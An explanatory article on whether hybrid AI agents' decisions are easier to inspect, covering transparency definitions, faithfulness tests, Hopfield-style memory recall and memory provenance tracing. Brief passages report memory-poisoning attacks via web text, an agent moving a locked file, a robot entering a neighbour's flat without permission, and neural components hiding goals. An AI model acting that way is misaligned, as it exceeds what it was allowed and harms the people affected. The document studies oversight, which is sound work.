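# Do agents built from an associative memory, a symbolic world model and a separate decision engine make choices that are easier to inspect?

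## What is a hybrid agent, and what would it mean to inspect its decisions?

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. One way to build an agent is to train a single neural network, called an end-to-end neural policy, that turns observations directly into actions. Anyone with access to the network can read all of its learned numbers, of which there can be millions or billions, but a single number has no meaning that a person could look up, and the reason for a given action is hard to find even for the people who trained the network.

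A hybrid agent divides decision-making among three parts. A learned associative memory recalls past cases similar to the present one. A symbolic world model, written as rules, logic or program code, predicts what would follow from each possible action. A decision engine compares the predictions and picks an action. Designers of such agents often say that this split makes each choice traceable, because an inspector can look up which cases the memory recalled and which rules applied, then change one and rerun the decision. How far that is true depends on how the parts connect, what they contain and how large they grow.

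The word "hybrid" also has an older meaning in agent research. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) distinguishes deliberative architectures, which reason over a symbolic model of the environment, from reactive ones, which have no such model and respond to stimuli with fixed condition-action rules. A hybrid architecture in this older sense combines the two so that the agent can both respond quickly and plan, and it need not contain a learned memory.

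### The parts of a hybrid agent

A memory or a set of rules can rarely use camera pixels and sensor readings directly. An encoder, which is itself a neural network, first turns them into vectors (lists of numbers) or symbols such as "floor wet". The agent's other parts receive only the encoder's output. A hybrid agent therefore still relies on a neural network to process its input, and the argument that its decisions are easier to inspect applies to the steps after encoding.

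An associative memory returns the stored items most similar to a cue, whereas ordinary computer memory returns the contents of a given address. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) defines it as content-addressable storage that can correct errors. For example, a person who sees a picture of a strawberry, even a distorted one, recalls the fruit's smell and taste. In the memories the paper studies, a stored item may be a single training example or a blend of many examples, consolidated during learning. An inspector who wants to know which past event influenced a decision will learn much less from a blend.

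A symbolic world model specifies the result of taking an action in a given state. *SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for simulated household tasks whose symbolic world uses PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL domain file lists the predicates (such as whether a door is open), the available actions, and what each action requires and changes. A problem file lists the objects present, the starting state and the goal. A validator program can check a proposed plan against these files and report that an action's precondition is not met or that the plan mentions an undefined object. *AGEL-Comp* (2026) instead represents its world model as a network of Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if all these conditions hold, then this follows".

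The decision engine compares possible actions and picks one. It is often a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to the goal. In *MemWM* (2026), a policy proposes several candidate actions, and the planner queries the world model to predict the state each would lead to, then scores the resulting path. Choosing an action and predicting its consequences are thus separate operations, and a program could log what passes between them.

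Real systems fit these definitions imperfectly. SCOPE has a symbolic world model and a separate symbolic memory, which uses fixed rules to turn past failures into entries about predicates and actions. But the plan is written by a vision-language model, a large neural network that takes in images and text (GPT-4o in the experiments). An inspector can read the plan and the validator's objections to it, but can't see why the network proposed that plan over another. Performance is one practical reason to accept this limit. In simple, unchanging scenes of the VirtualHome benchmark, SCOPE completed 88.2% of tasks and NESYC, a system with a classical planner, completed 90.1%. When new properties and dependencies kept appearing during the run, SCOPE completed 87.6% and NESYC 56.3%. SCOPE also revises its symbolic world model as it runs, so the choice of planner may explain only part of the gap.

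The parts produce a decision trace, which records what the memory retrieved, what the world model predicted and what the decision engine compared before the agent acted. Some designers treat this record as the main product. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a memory of past cases, logs every decision cycle and never overwrites its stores, so that someone can later reconstruct any decision. The paper argues that an agent does not deserve trust, however capable, if nobody can inspect its decisions.

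### Who proposes the separation, and why

Readability is seldom the only reason to build an agent from separate modules, and sometimes it is a minor one. In *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*, Wheeler and Jeunen (2025), who work at the company Aampe, propose separate modules mainly so that agents can adapt. They compare a large language model to human procedural memory, which automates practised skills such as piano playing. In their view, it does well where rules are stable and feedback is clear, but badly in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth called "wicked" environments, where rules shift and feedback is sparse or ambiguous. For example, a customer who leaves a shop's website after seeing a recommendation may be dissatisfied, distracted or undecided, and a model that starts each session afresh cannot learn which.

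They address this with a learner outside the language model. A semantic module organises facts and concepts, and an associative module links states and actions that have occurred together. The learner tracks which actions work for which users and passes a summary to the language model, which turns it into a message. They list interpretability as an advantage, along with clearer control boundaries and the freedom to retrain one module without rebuilding the rest. They also acknowledge that the modules need coordination and that an error in one can spread to the next.

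*Computational Concept of the Psyche* (Kolonin and Krykov, 2026) proposes an agent closer to the full hybrid design. The agent keeps a long-term log of its experience and, above that, a model of how it and its environment interact. A decision function then selects the next state to aim for by weighing how useful each reachable state would be against how probable it is. The model can be either an associative neural network or a graph of symbolic statements that people can read, and Kolonin and Krykov propose that knowledge could move between the two. Anyone inspecting such an agent would need to know which form had produced a given decision. Kolonin and Krykov tested a minimal version on one-player ping-pong. It learned reliably when it gave more weight to gaining rewards than to avoiding penalties, and equal weights slowed its learning or, in some settings, prevented it. The test did not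 show whether anyone could follow the agent's choices.

Opacity is a more central complaint in *Adaptive Modular Agent Architecture for Hybrid Two-Level Reasoning* (2025), which cites it, along with computing costs, as a reason why deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by reward) has seen limited adoption in many areas.

Yang (2026) makes the most developed safety argument in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*. Most research on explaining language models is post-hoc, meaning that an outside tool reconstructs what a network computed after the network has finished. This can be too late for an agent that moves money or steers a car. Yang wants models to pass through checkpoints on the way to an output. People must be able to understand what a checkpoint means without an extra decoding tool, and changing its value must change the computation that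 follows. In Yang's example, a customer-service agent works out a refund. The refund amount is a checkpoint, and an auditor can stop or correct it before the agent pays.

Yang also argues for having several readable checkpoints with opaque computation in between. With only one, an auditor sees a single cross-section of a long computation and cannot tell where an error began. Making everything readable would limit how many concepts the network can represent. Neural networks represent far more concepts than they have dimensions by assigning concepts to nearly perpendicular directions. Forcing each direction to stand for one concept would cut the number of concepts from exponential in the number of dimensions to linear. Yang is proposing a design more than reporting one that works at scale, and acknowledges that most existing models of this type have a small neural component and serve one narrow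 domain.

### A robot and two corridors

An invented example, small enough to compute by hand, shows what a decision trace contains. A delivery robot must choose between two corridors. Corridor A takes 10 seconds, but it is sometimes wet, and a robot that slips loses 120 seconds. Corridor B takes 25 seconds and has no risk of slipping.

The robot's camera looks down corridor A, and the encoder turns the image into a vector, which serves as the cue. The memory holds three episodes, each with a vector of its own and a note of whether the floor was wet. It compares the cue with each episode and finds similarities of 0.9 (A was wet), 0.8 (A was dry) and 0.1 (A was dry). It then converts the similarities into weights that add up to 1:

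weight of an episode = exp(10 × its similarity) ÷ the sum of exp(10 × similarity) over all three episodes

The three exponentials are about 8,103, 2,981 and 2.7, so the weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00. Only the episode with weight 0.73 records a wet floor, so the estimated chance that the floor is wet now is 0.73. This weighting rule is the softmax, which many neural networks use. The multiplier, here 10, controls how much of the weight goes to the best match. *Robust Auto-associative Memory via Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Networks* (2026) describes the same rule in modern Hopfield networks, a family of associative memories, where the multiplier is written β.

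The world model then applies its rule that a wet floor causes a slip with probability 0.2 and a dry floor never does. The expected time for corridor A is therefore 10 + 0.73 × 0.2 × 120, or 27.5 seconds. The decision engine compares this with 25 seconds for corridor B and sends the robot down B, and the whole trace fits in a small table.

| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| Cue | Encoder's vector for the current view of corridor A |
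| Recalled | Episode 1: A wet, similarity 0.9, weight 0.73 |
| | Episode 2: A dry, similarity 0.8, weight 0.27 |
| | Episode 3: A dry, similarity 0.1, weight 0.00 |
| Estimate | Chance that A is wet: 0.73 |
| Rule applied | Wet floor → slip with chance 0.2; a slip costs 120 s |
| Predicted time, A | 10 + 0.73 × 0.2 × 120 = 27.5 s |
| Predicted time, B | 25 s |
| Choice | B, the shorter predicted time |

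A counterfactual test changes one item, such as a memory or a rule, and reruns the decision to see whether it changes. Suppose an inspector deletes episode 1. The two remaining episodes both record a dry floor, so the estimated chance of a wet floor falls to zero. The expected time for corridor A is now 10 seconds, and the robot takes A. The trace suggested that this memory made the difference, and the test confirms it. If the inspector deletes episode 3 instead, the robot still takes B, as expected from that episode's weight of 0.00.

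Another test is to vary the similarities. Corridor A's expected time is 10 + 24 × p seconds, where p is the chance of a wet floor, so the two corridors tie at 25 seconds when p is 0.625. With three episodes like these, p depends almost entirely on the gap between the two highest similarities. If that gap shrinks from 0.10 to below about 0.05, p drops below 0.625 and the robot takes A. For example, if the encoder had scored episode 2 at 0.86 instead of 0.80, corridor A's expected time would have been 24.4 seconds.

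The trace records both similarities exactly but doesn't explain why they differ. The encoder may have responded to the sheen of water on the floor, or the cue and episode 1 may both come from late afternoon, when sunlight falls through the same window. The table would look the same in either case, so the inspector would need to study the encoder, a neural network, to find the reason.

Other entries are easier to challenge. For example, a building manager could compare the rule's slip chance with a log of actual slips, and lowering it from 0.20 to 0.17 also sends the robot down A. Reducing the multiplier from 10 to 5 lowers the chance of wet to 0.62 and makes corridor A the better choice by a fraction of a second. A designer chose that multiplier, probably long before the robot saw this corridor, and a trace that records only weights would omit it.

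### Three senses of transparency

Whether this robot counts as transparent depends on what the word means. The standard analysis in machine learning is Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton complained that researchers called their models interpretable without agreeing on what that meant, and he separates three senses of transparency.

Simulatability, the strictest, requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. The corridor robot passes from the similarities onward, since the arithmetic takes a few minutes with a calculator. The encoder fails because nobody can work through a large neural network by hand. Lipton also notes that a model's size can grow much faster than the work needed for a single decision. A decision tree may have a vast number of branches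 while any one case follows a short path through them. A memory with a million episodes could likewise produce a short trace if only a handful of episodes receive any weight.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The slip chance of 0.2 and the 120-second penalty meet this standard, but the vectors do not. Lipton requires the inputs themselves to be interpretable, which rules out models that use anonymous features. Lipton also warns that parameters can seem easier to interpret than they are. In a linear model, the weight connecting vaccination with flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency, so readers can misinterpret even a readable number if they don't know what else is in the model.

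Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges on a single solution, even for data nobody has seen yet. There is no such guarantee for deep learning. In the corridor robot, this matters for the encoder, because training it again could change every similarity in the memory at once, and the designers could not predict by how much.

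The claim that hybrid agents are easier to inspect can therefore be true in one sense and false in another. Lipton advises choosing a definition of interpretability before making any claim about it. Humans meet none of the three definitions. They explain their decisions afterwards, and the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the decision.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

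That last possibility leads to a distinction that matters for most of the later evidence, between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers on language systems often confused the two, and that the confusion is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is merely plausible but the judge takes it for the program's real reasoning, the result may be worse than having no explanation.

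Jacovi and Goldberg point out that readers cannot judge for themselves whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people do their jobs without matching the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, although the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answers.

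A list of past cases can be part of how a decision was made or an explanation added afterwards. Lipton reviews a post-hoc method called explanation by example, in which a trained network gives its answer and a separate step then looks up the most similar cases, much as a doctor might cite case studies to support a treatment. In the corridor robot, the recalled episodes enter the calculation itself. The two lists would look identical, but the deletion test distinguishes them, because deleting a case from a list compiled afterwards does not change the answer.

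Jacovi and Goldberg describe tests of this kind as erasure, which means removing what the explanation lists as important and checking whether the decision changes. Other researchers split this into two measures, comprehensiveness (how much the decision changes when the important items are removed) and sufficiency (whether the important items alone produce it). Episode 1 does well on both measures. The robot changes corridor when episode 1 is removed. When only episode 1 is kept, the chance of wet is 1, corridor A takes 34 seconds, and the robot still chooses B.

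*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general principle that such a test must be able to refute an explanation as well as support it. A method cannot be explaining a model if its output stays the same after random weights replace the learned ones, and the paper cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some explanation methods behave this way.

Jacovi and Goldberg also oppose giving a model credit just because its designers call it inherently interpretable. Attention, a mechanism by which a network weights parts of its input, was once considered inherently interpretable, but later experiments cast doubt on this. The softmax weights in the corridor example closely resemble attention weights, so the warning applies to them too, and a hybrid agent's trace has to pass the same tests as any other explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any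 explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation leaves something out. They recommend asking how faithful it is, and for which tasks and inputs.

### Four premises behind the claim

For a decision trace to make a hybrid agent easier to inspect, four things have to hold, at least approximately:

1. The decision passes through the listed parts and by no other route.
2. A person can read the content of each part.
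3. What the person reads means what it appears to mean.
4. A person can follow the record at its real size.

A bypass is a route by which information affects the decision without appearing in the trace. Suppose the corridor robot's designers also feed the encoder's vector straight into the decision engine, where a small learned network adds a correction to each predicted time. The robot would still use the recalled episodes and the slip rule, and the trace might still read sensibly, but the correction could decide the close cases. Counterfactual tests are a good way to detect a bypass. If the trace implies that deleting episode 1 should flip the choice, but the robot still goes down corridor B, something outside the trace is affecting the decision.

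Some designers try to prevent bypasses by the way they connect the components. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, sketch a robot for nuclear sites that sends all its information through one "central executive". This contains a symbolic agent, which makes the high-level decisions, and an explainer, which stores what the agent believed and which plan it triggered. Neural networks handle only narrower jobs, such as classifying images. In their example, a rover on patrol in a waste store senses an obstacle and heads for a different waypoint. If an operator asks why it went there, the explainer can report the belief that caused the change of plan. A safety inspector can also ask why the rover cannot go to a certain spot. The explainer then runs a counterfactual test by having the agent try out the instruction internally,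 and reports what blocks it.

The design, which had not yet been implemented, allows one exception to routing messages through the central executive. To avoid bottlenecks, components may communicate directly as long as the executive receives a copy. The copy puts the message on record but cannot by itself show what the receiving component did with it.

LawZero, an AI safety research organisation, uses a similar constraint in a system that is deliberately not an agent. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes one component that proposes causal hypotheses in a form people can inspect, and another, a neural network, that estimates probabilities. Predictions have to pass through the causal model. The authors accept that the neural network might acquire implicit preferences. They expect this constraint to make goals harder to hide, but the work is still under way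 and hasn't yet confirmed this.

An agent could send every decision through its memory and still be hard to inspect if that memory stores only vectors. NLProlog, Yang's leading example of a suitable model, is only partly readable. Its proofs consist of named logical steps that an auditor can check, but within each step a neural network scores how similar two expressions are, and that scoring is opaque. The corridor robot's chain of reasoning is also readable but depends on similarity scores of unknown origin.

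An agent's contents may mislead even when they are perfectly legible. Grounding is the link between a symbol inside the agent and the thing in the world it is supposed to represent. If the detector that wrote "wet" in episode 1 really responds to glare, the trace is faithful, because the entry did cause the decision, but a person who reads it will still draw the wrong conclusion. Deleting the episode flips the choice whether or not the label is correct, so this counterfactual test would not expose the mistake. Lassiter and Bent report that Wooldridge and Jennings listed the accurate and timely translation of the real world into symbols among the main weaknesses of deliberative agents in 1995. Zhan and colleagues encounter a practical version of this problem in SCOPE, whose agent may find out that it cannot grasp an object only after trying to, because the camera image gave no sign of it.

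A system can be too large to inspect easily even if it meets every other condition for inspection. Lipton argues that rule-based systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Luckcuck and colleagues say that too much detail can also delay an operator at a critical moment.

Testing also gets harder as the memory grows. Deleting the corridor robot's episodes one at a time takes three runs. A memory of 10,000 episodes takes 10,000 runs, and deleting every possible pair takes almost 50 million. Testing pairs matters because either of two memories may be enough to produce the same choice. If the corridor robot had stored episode 1 twice, it would still choose corridor B after losing either copy. An inspector who deleted one episode at a time would wrongly conclude that neither copy mattered.

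## What can be read from a learned associative memory?

An inspector can delete one item from an associative memory and rerun the decision only if the memory stores items separately and the inspector can tell what each one is. Some associative memories hold dated records in plain language. Others hold vectors with no readable label, or a single vector to which the agent has added everything it has seen. Inspection also depends on the recall rule, which may return one stored item or a mixture of many.

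### Recall in a modern Hopfield network

A Hopfield network recovers a stored pattern from a partial or distorted cue. The original 1982 version merges all its patterns into one matrix of weights, as *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) sets out, so it contains no list of items to read. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, describe a modern version that keeps every pattern as a separate vector. Recall takes four steps:

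1. The stored patterns form the columns of a matrix X, and the cue is a vector ξ of the same length.
2. The network multiplies each pattern by the cue, which gives one similarity per pattern. In matrix form this is Xᵀξ.
3. It turns the similarities into weights with the softmax and its multiplier β, as in the corridor example.
4. It returns the average of the stored patterns under those weights.

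The new vector is X softmax(βXᵀξ). The network can stop there or use this vector as the next cue and repeat until it stops changing.

To see what β does, suppose the memory holds A = (1, 0), B = (0.94, 0.34) and C = (0, 1). A and B are 20 degrees apart. The cue lies between them, 5 degrees from A, and its similarities to A, B and C are 0.996, 0.966 and 0.087.

| β | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Recalled vector |
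|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.17 | (0.81, 0.31) |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.00 | (0.97, 0.15) |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | (1.00, 0.02) |

The network can fairly be said to have recalled A when β is 100, but when β is 10 it returns a vector that is not one of the stored patterns. If it then repeats the update, the weights of A and B settle at about 0.5 each, even when the cue is an exact copy of A. Ramsauer and colleagues call this kind of resting point a metastable state. The network can also settle close to a single pattern, or on an average of all the stored patterns.

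The outcome depends on β and on how distinct the patterns are. The separation Δ of a pattern is its similarity to itself minus its highest similarity to any other pattern. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that if a cue is close enough to a stored pattern, the network settles within 2e(N − 1)M exp(−βΔ) of that pattern, where N is the number of patterns and M is the length of the longest. In the example, A has a separation of 0.06, so the bound is about 0.03 when β is 100 but about 6 when β is 10, which is too large to guarantee anything. An agent's routine episodes resemble one another, so they are the most likely to blend, while an unusual event is easier to trace.

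A blend has no single source episode. In a memory with thousands of patterns and only a few hundred dimensions, many different sets of weights can produce the same vector, so an inspector cannot identify the episodes from the vector alone. The agent has to log the weights when it recalls. Logging only the top matches may not be enough. If one episode has a weight of 0.1 and 900 others have 0.001 each, the top match contributes a tenth of the result.

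Blending is common in trained networks. Ramsauer and colleagues show that the Hopfield update is the same operation as attention in transformers, the networks behind large language models, with β set to 1 divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension. When they examined trained transformers, they found that the early layers mostly averaged over all patterns and the later layers over subsets. Attention also applies one learned transformation to a pattern before comparing it with the cue and another before passing it on. The vector that is matched can therefore differ from the vector that is returned, and a trace would need to record both.

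### Records, learned vectors and superposed vectors

A memory store is easiest to read when it keeps separate records with text attached. The agent searches by comparing vectors, but each vector points to a sentence, an image or a log entry that a person can open. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) calls such memories directly interpretable. DeChant asks that users be able to read an agent's memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system. One reason is that an agent may reuse an episode it misunderstood. In DeChant's example, a household robot sees its owner fetch sugar from the neighbour's apartment. When asked to bake cookies, the robot enters the apartment without asking, because it did not understand that the owner had asked permission.

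DeChant expects raw records, especially video, to be too bulky for most agents. Compressed memories would then have to be indirectly interpretable, meaning the system can summarise them accurately or answer questions about them, such as what was different this time. A reader of such a memory relies on the model that writes the summary, which can produce a plausible account that leaves out what mattered.

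Some associative memories contain only learned vectors. Batra and Sukhatme (2025), in *Zero shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, train an agent to control simulated bodies from camera images. Its encoder reduces each image to a short list of numbers, and the memory replaces each number with the nearest value from a small learned set. If the background changes to a colour the agent has never seen, the memory can map the affected numbers back to familiar values and leave the others alone. Batra and Sukhatme want each number to represent one feature of the scene, which would make the memory easier to read. But they acknowledge that many different sets of features fit the same images equally well, so training cannot reliably recover the true ones. The stored values also come from training as a whole, so an inspector cannot trace them to particular past events.

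A vector symbolic memory adds all its items together into one vector. Each object and each position has its own long random vector. To store "the cup is at position 12", the agent multiplies the two vectors element by element and adds the product to the running total. To find the cup, it multiplies the cup's vector by each position vector, compares each product with the total and picks the position whose product matches best. Anyone with the list of object and position vectors can run the same query, but it only gives each position a score, and the other items in the total add noise to that score.

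With vectors of 256 elements, each +1 or −1, the right position scores 256 on average. Every other stored item disturbs the score by a random amount, typically 16, the square root of 256. The total disturbance is typically about 72 with 21 objects in memory and about 193 with 147. With 147 objects and dozens of wrong positions, one of the wrong positions will often score higher than the right one by chance.

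*Vector Field Transforms* (Chung, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured this on an 8-by-8 grid. At the most crowded setting, one version of the flat memory found the right position 20.3% of the time, and a version with complex numbers did so 37.3% of the time. Giving each grid cell its own small memory raised both to 100%, while longer vectors did not close the gap. The local memories are also easier to inspect, because a person can go straight to one cell and test only for the objects that might be there, which the flat memory does not allow. A person can still subtract an item exactly from the flat memory's total, but only if they already know what the agent added.

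### Semantic HELM, a memory that takes in words

An agent that sees only images can still have a readable memory if something translates the images into words. *Semantic HELM* (Paischer, Adler and colleagues, 2023) describes an early agent of this kind. Its predecessor, HELM, used Hopfield recall with a language model's vocabulary as the stored patterns. A random matrix projected each image into the space of word vectors, and the softmax returned a weighted average of the word vectors. Because this projection linked images to words arbitrarily, a reader could not interpret the result.

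Semantic HELM instead uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images to produce similar vectors for a picture and its matching text. Before the agent starts, CLIP encodes each token (a word or word fragment) that it shares with a pretrained language model. In some environments, the system first places the token in a phrase such as "a screenshot of a ...". During play, CLIP encodes the current view, and the system retrieves the tokens whose vectors are most similar to the view's vector. The language model processes these tokens as text and condenses those retrieved so far into one vector. The policy network then chooses an action based on that vector and the output of a separate network that processes the current image.

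The clearest success came on a recognition task from Psychlab, a set of tests modelled on cognitive psychology. The agent watches a stream of objects for about 2,000 steps and has to indicate whether it has seen each one before, so it can need to remember up to 50 objects. After 10 million steps of training, Semantic HELM clearly outperformed the other agents compared. Two versions of Dreamer, which learns a neural world model, did no better than chance. Earlier methods had needed billions of steps on this task.

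The memory helped less on other tasks, often because they didn't require memory. In Avalon, a 3D survival game where a score of 1 is human level, the agent scored 0.155, which was not significantly different from the 0.146 of an agent with no memory. On a set of small 3D tasks, the agent matched its immediate predecessor, and one version of Dreamer beat both.

The readable words helped with debugging. In the recognition task, they let the researchers see that the memory sometimes confused two objects, whereas an opaque memory would have shown only a lower score. The researchers traced most of these errors to low image resolution and found that sharper images fixed them.

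But a readable word can still describe an object wrongly. In a simple grid world, the agent had to remember whether it had seen a ball or a key and find the same object at the end of a corridor. The system mostly described the ball as "miner" and the key as "narrow", so a person reading "miner" in the log would not know that it meant a ball. The agent still learned the task, faster than the newer version of Dreamer, because the two objects consistently received different words.

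The words are also single tokens, which can name objects but cannot easily express how they relate, such as which one is on the left. More importantly, the policy acts on the language model's vector, not the words, so the log shows what entered the memory at each step but not what the vector still contained a thousand steps later. The policy also receives the current image through a network that does not convert it to words. Performance fell when Paischer and colleagues replaced that network with CLIP, which would have made this route more readable.

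### What was recalled, why, and whether it changed the action

Agents built on large language models often store memories as text, which an inspector can read directly. But the inspector also needs to know why the agent recalled a particular memory and whether that memory changed the agent's action.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what LLM agents do and classifies the links in a trace by where they come from. A link is instrumented if the software running the agent logged it, for example when a search returned a certain record. Whether the agent's action depended on that record is always inferred, because finding out requires removing the record and rerunning the agent, or a comparable test. A link is declared if the agent itself reports that it relied on a memory. Declared links are the weakest kind, because a model can cite a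 passage it never used or act on a memory it never mentions.

The survey also distinguishes between a memory influencing a decision and supporting it. A false memory can cause an action without giving a good reason for it, so finding that a memory changed a decision explains the decision but does not show that it was justified.

A log can only partly explain why the memory returned a record. It can hold the query and the similarity scores, but the scores come from an encoder, as they did for the robot choosing between corridors, and they don't show why the encoder rated a record as similar. A high score is also weak evidence that the record is true. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity*, filled a memory with both correct answers and common misconceptions. Models that used everything the search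 returned gave false answers to 53.0% of questions, compared with 23.0% when they had no memory.

Zhang and colleagues then added a controller between the search and the model. It computes two readable scores, one for confidence and one for how well the signals agree, and can reject a memory. In this test, false answers fell to 23.3%, about the same as with no memory, so the controller removed the harm but did not make the memory useful. An auditor can check both scores, but they measure relevance, agreement between memories and the riskiness of the topic, so a set of memories that agree on a falsehood would still look reliable.

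Recalled information can also be in a model's input and have no effect. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) gives an agent a second model that maintains a memory and decides at each step whether to send a reminder. On average across three customer-service domains, this worked better than showing the agent the whole memory or reminding it at every step. The reminders helped when they repeated information that the agent had already seen but was no longer using. A log of what the agent had seen would have listed that information even while the agent wasn't using it.

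*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) distinguishes more clearly between an agent having a record and acting on it. The experiment uses pairs of prompts for a file-handling agent that are identical except that a certain file is locked in one and unlocked in the other. When the agent wrote its own reasoning, the researchers never saw it move the locked file. They then gave it the locked version of the history with reasoning written for the unlocked version. One model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and another in 41 of 104, so the action often followed the reasoning even though the history correctly showed that the file was locked.

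Experimenters usually test a memory's influence by removing it, but they can also change the situation. *MemHarness* (2026) keeps the memory fixed and alters one fact in the current observation so that the memory no longer applies. An agent that uses its memories properly should then stop relying on it, while one that copies old episodes would carry on as before.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, offer a method for finding the influential items in a long history. They take an action the agent has already chosen and show the model the history one piece at a time. After each piece, they measure how likely the model considers that action:

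gain of piece i = log p(action | pieces 1 to i) − log p(action | pieces 1 to i − 1)

A large gain means that the piece made the agent more likely to take the action. Each sentence in that piece then gets two scores. The first, a version of comprehensiveness, is how far the action's probability drops without the sentence. The second, a version of sufficiency, is how well the sentence alone supports the action.

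In one case, the designers told a financial assistant to be extremely frugal. The user reported that an expensive laptop had earned them $800, and later asked about a $1,000 chair. The assistant recommended buying the chair. The method traced this advice to the laptop report, specifically to the sentence about the $800. A failure detector would catch no error in the recommendation itself, so an inspector would need a method like this to notice that one lucky purchase had overridden the instructions.

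The evidence for the method is thin, however. Qian and colleagues tested it on eight histories of their own design. The top-ranked sentence matched the judgement of five human annotators 94% of the time, compared with 81% for leaving out one sentence at a time. But the annotators were guessing what had driven the model, so the figure measures whether the explanations are plausible to people more than whether they are faithful. The gain also depends on order, so if two pieces contain the same information, the earlier one is likely to get most of the gain. The sentence scores don't account for anything that came after the piece in question, so a sentence may score highly even though later text would have led to the same action without it.

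### How errors enter a memory that the agent writes

Many agents write their own conclusions into the store they later search, so they can retrieve a wrong conclusion and treat it as evidence. Summaries lose details, guesses about a user are later treated as facts, and an incorrect update may replace a correct entry. Outsiders can also add errors. Wang and colleagues describe attacks in which text from a web page or document enters an agent's memory and affects its behaviour in later sessions.

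Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied how such errors spread. Their agent answers questions using records drawn at random from its store, adds each answer as a new record, and never deletes anything. In one set of 220 runs, 90% of the starting records were false. False records came to dominate the store in 173 runs and true ones in 39, while only 8 runs ended in between, so an average across the runs would describe almost none of them.

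The measured probability that a model would repeat a falsehood, given the share of false records it had just read, largely determined whether a store moved toward true or false records. In tests with real facts from Wikidata, this probability predicted the direction correctly in 353 of 360 runs. Models copied falsehoods less when they already knew the fact, but more capable models were still affected. Among frontier models, falsehoods took over in 85% of runs.

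One remedy, a filter that admitted only answers consistent with the existing records, made the problem worse because most of those records were false. Labelling records with their origin made no difference unless the label was related to whether the record was true. When the researchers added a fixed number of verified facts, the timing mattered more than the share of verified facts in the store. These rates apply to random retrieval. Ranking records by similarity, as an associative memory does, changed the takeover rate by 50 percentage points, so the rates cannot be assumed to hold for a hybrid agent. The feedback loop, however, can occur in any agent that reads what it has written.

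### MemTrace and the search for the faulty step

An error may surface long after the agent wrote it, and a chronological log gives little help in tracing it back. *MEMTRACE* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adds tracing code to a memory system to produce a graph of every piece of data (a message, a stored memory, a summary, a prompt) and every operation that used or changed it. Someone can follow the links from a wrong answer back to the message the information came from.

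To test whether this makes errors easier to find, they ran four memory systems on public datasets of long conversations, and human annotators studied 160 of the failures. For each failure, the annotators identified the earliest operation that, if corrected, would have made the answer correct, assuming every later step worked properly. They also classified the error, for example as a detail lost while the system extracted facts or a relevant memory missed by the search.

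MemTrace then gives the job to a language model. The model receives the correct answer, uses it to find the messages most likely to matter, and follows the graph forward from them, checking each operation. A variant removes the links between operations and lets the model search the operations' descriptions by keyword. The comparison method reads the whole log at once. The results below use GPT-5.4 as the model.

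| Method | Correct error type | Correct faulty operation | Tokens per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log at once | 51.9% | 18.8% | 1.2 million |
| Follow the graph | 54.4% | 38.1% | 1.9 million |
| Search the operations | 53.8% | 46.3% | 0.3 million |

Structure helped a good deal, but the best method still missed the faulty operation more than half the time. Faults are hard to find because the traces can reach tens of megabytes and information can go missing at many steps, even though nearly everything in them is readable text. The results also depend heavily on the memory's design. The search method found 87.5% of the faulty operations in a system that simply stores and retrieves passages, but only 7.5% in one that keeps rewriting a single long context.

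With the long-context system excluded, the graph method found 44.2% of the faulty operations, and 58.3% when it was given the relevant source messages and a short description of how the system works. Someone inspecting a deployed agent may have neither the messages nor the description, and may not know the correct answer.

Even imperfect diagnoses helped with repairs. Deng and colleagues used them to rewrite the prompts of a memory system called Mem0, and its score on one benchmark rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. The same kind of automatic rewriting without the diagnoses lowered the score to 44.7%. The diagnoses also showed that Mem0 tended to keep the gist of what users said but lose the details, and that some updates changed a memory's date but not its content. Someone reading such a memory would see a correct statement with a wrong date and no sign that it had been changed.

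### What a provenance record has to hold

A memory's provenance is where it came from, what changed it and what it later affected. Wang and colleagues list what an agent should record when it writes a memory and when it retrieves one. The table lists their main requirements and adds the weights and encoder version, which matter for recall from vectors.

| What to record | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
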